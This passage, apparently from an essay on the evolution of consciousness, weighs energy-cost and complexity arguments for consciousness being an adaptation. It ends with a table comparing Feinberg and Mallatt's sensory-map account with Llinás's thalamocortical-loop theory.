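The number three is also uncertain. We have no direct evidence that an octopus or a bee is conscious, so we have to infer it from their brains or what they can learn. If the last common ancestor of all three groups was already conscious, there was only one origin. Fitch and colleagues say that we can study this question rigorously only once we have a well-defined account of what consciousness does.

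### What evidence of cost would add

Feinberg and Mallatt argue that if consciousness were useless, vertebrates would have lost it by now, because complex brains use a great deal of energy. Animals do lose parts that use a lot of energy when they no longer need them. Snakes lost the legs their ancestors had, and Feinberg and Mallatt think that some arthropods may have lost consciousness when they became parasites.

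Amitani points out that the argument works only if selection could remove experience and leave the rest of the brain alone. If a species has white horns that attract predators, selection will eventually make them brown, provided they could just as easily be brown. But if the horns can grow only from white material, they will stay white for as long as having horns is worth the danger. Experience might similarly survive because it comes with a useful brain. Feinberg and Mallatt make this possibility harder to rule out, because they also stress how closely experience is tied to particular brain activity.

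In 2000 Shawn Nichols and Todd Grantham argued instead that the complexity of consciousness is evidence that it is an adaptation. Our experience combines sight, sound and touch, which requires many parts of the brain to work together, and organs that complex are usually adaptations. We could tell that the eye was an adaptation, for example, without knowing exactly what it was for. But the brain might combine the senses unconsciously, and experience might be a by-product of the result. In that case, the complexity would be evidence that the combining process is an adaptation, but not that experience is.

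To use energy use as evidence that consciousness is an adaptation, researchers would have to show that experience needs energy beyond what the brain's other functions use. Suppose they found that experience depended on a circuit that used 2% of an animal's energy, and that animals could lose the circuit without losing anything else we knew of. If the circuit had still survived for hundreds of millions of years in many lineages, it would be hard to believe that it did nothing. Nobody has found such a circuit, and nobody ever will if experience is identical with some useful brain activity, because removing the experience would mean removing the activity.

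### Two accounts compared

Llinás's theory that experience depends on loops between the thalamus and the cortex is the best rhythm theory to compare with Feinberg and Mallatt's, because it proposes a reason why the mind evolved. Rhythms leave no fossils, so their history is harder to trace than that of eyes. But rhythms vary between people, so researchers can measure how heritable the differences are, and twin studies suggest that genes account for much of the variation in the alpha rhythm.

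The table includes Brandon's five conditions and two questions that follow from Mikhalevich's difficulties.

| Requirement | Feinberg and Mallatt: sensory maps | Llinás: loops working in step |
|---|---|---|
| Did selection occur? | Indirect evidence from fossils and living relatives, but none about survival rates | No evidence comparing animals with and without the loops |
| What was the ecological reason? | Predators and prey that saw better did better | Moving animals had to predict what would happen next |
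| Is the trait heritable? | Some genes that help to lay out the maps are known, but not how early animals varied | Some human rhythms are heritable, but little is known about early animals |
| What was the population like? | Unknown | Unknown |
| Which form came first? | Probably eyes that could not form images, and brains without visual maps | Unclear, since many animals have rhythms but not necessarily these loops |
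| How can we tell which animals have experience? | By assuming that the maps and other listed features go with it | By assuming that the loops go with it |
| Are the brain feature and experience one trait? | Not shown, since maps might work without feeling | Not shown, since the loops might work without feeling |
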